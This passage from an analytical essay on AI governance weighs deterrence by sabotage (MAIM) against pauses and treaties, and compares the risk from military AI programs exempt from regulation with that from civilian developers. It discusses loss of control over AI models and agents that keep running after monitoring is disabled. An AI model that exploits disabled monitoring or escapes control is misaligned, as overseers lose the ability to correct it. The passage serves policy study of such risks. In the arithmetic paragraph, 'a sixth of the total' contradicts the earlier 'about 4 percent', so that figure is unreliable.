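States could also try to stop a dangerous project before it produced an AI that needed containing. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the system of deterrence by sabotage that Fujimoto and Benz describe. When a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals have reason to attack the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control of its AI, because a state that kept control would have power over them, and a loss of control could endanger everyone. The rivals could secretly degrade the project's training runs, attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centers.

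According to the proposal, AI powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, the proposal recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. Successful deterrence would mainly lower p in the formula, by preventing the riskiest projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

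MAIM is also a poor fit for many exempt programs. Rivals cannot deter a project they do not know about. An army that connects a commercial model to too many networks is not seeking dominance, so rivals probably would not sabotage it, but it could still lose control of the model. A clumsy attack might even cause the accident it was meant to prevent, for example by disabling a project's monitoring while its agents kept running.

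Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause as an alternative to deterrence because each side would fear the other's secret work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries could sign a safety agreement and continue development in classified programs. Deterrence does not require rivals to trust each other, but they must still find each other's hidden projects, which is also the hardest part of enforcing a treaty.

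### Whether civilian developers are any safer

The illustration assumes that regulation has cut each civilian developer's risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The Hugging Face break-in and the other failures alleged at OpenAI are reasons to doubt that regulation has reduced the risk that much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability to get them to adopt the best practices. Civilian law is only beginning to provide these. Illinois, for example, will not require outside audits until 2028.

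If regulation had achieved nothing so far, the five civilian developers would each still have a 1 percent risk. With c at 0.2 for the exempt program alone, the total risk would be 5.09 percent, about 4 percent of it from that program. Shutting the program down would reduce the total by 0.19 percentage points, while halving the civilian developers' risk would reduce it by 2.4 points. Even if nobody could contain the exempt program's failures, the program would account for only a sixth of the total.

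Most of the risk probably lies with civilian developers currently. They train the most capable models, run them internally before anyone else has them, and in some cases use them for AI research. Military programs mostly receive finished models later and, as far as the public record shows, use them largely for narrower work.

The number of known incidents is much weaker evidence for this conclusion, because classified programs could have had just as many without outsiders knowing. The balance could shift if civilian regulation began to work, or if armed forces gave their agents more freedom, as Army Cyber Command plans to do.
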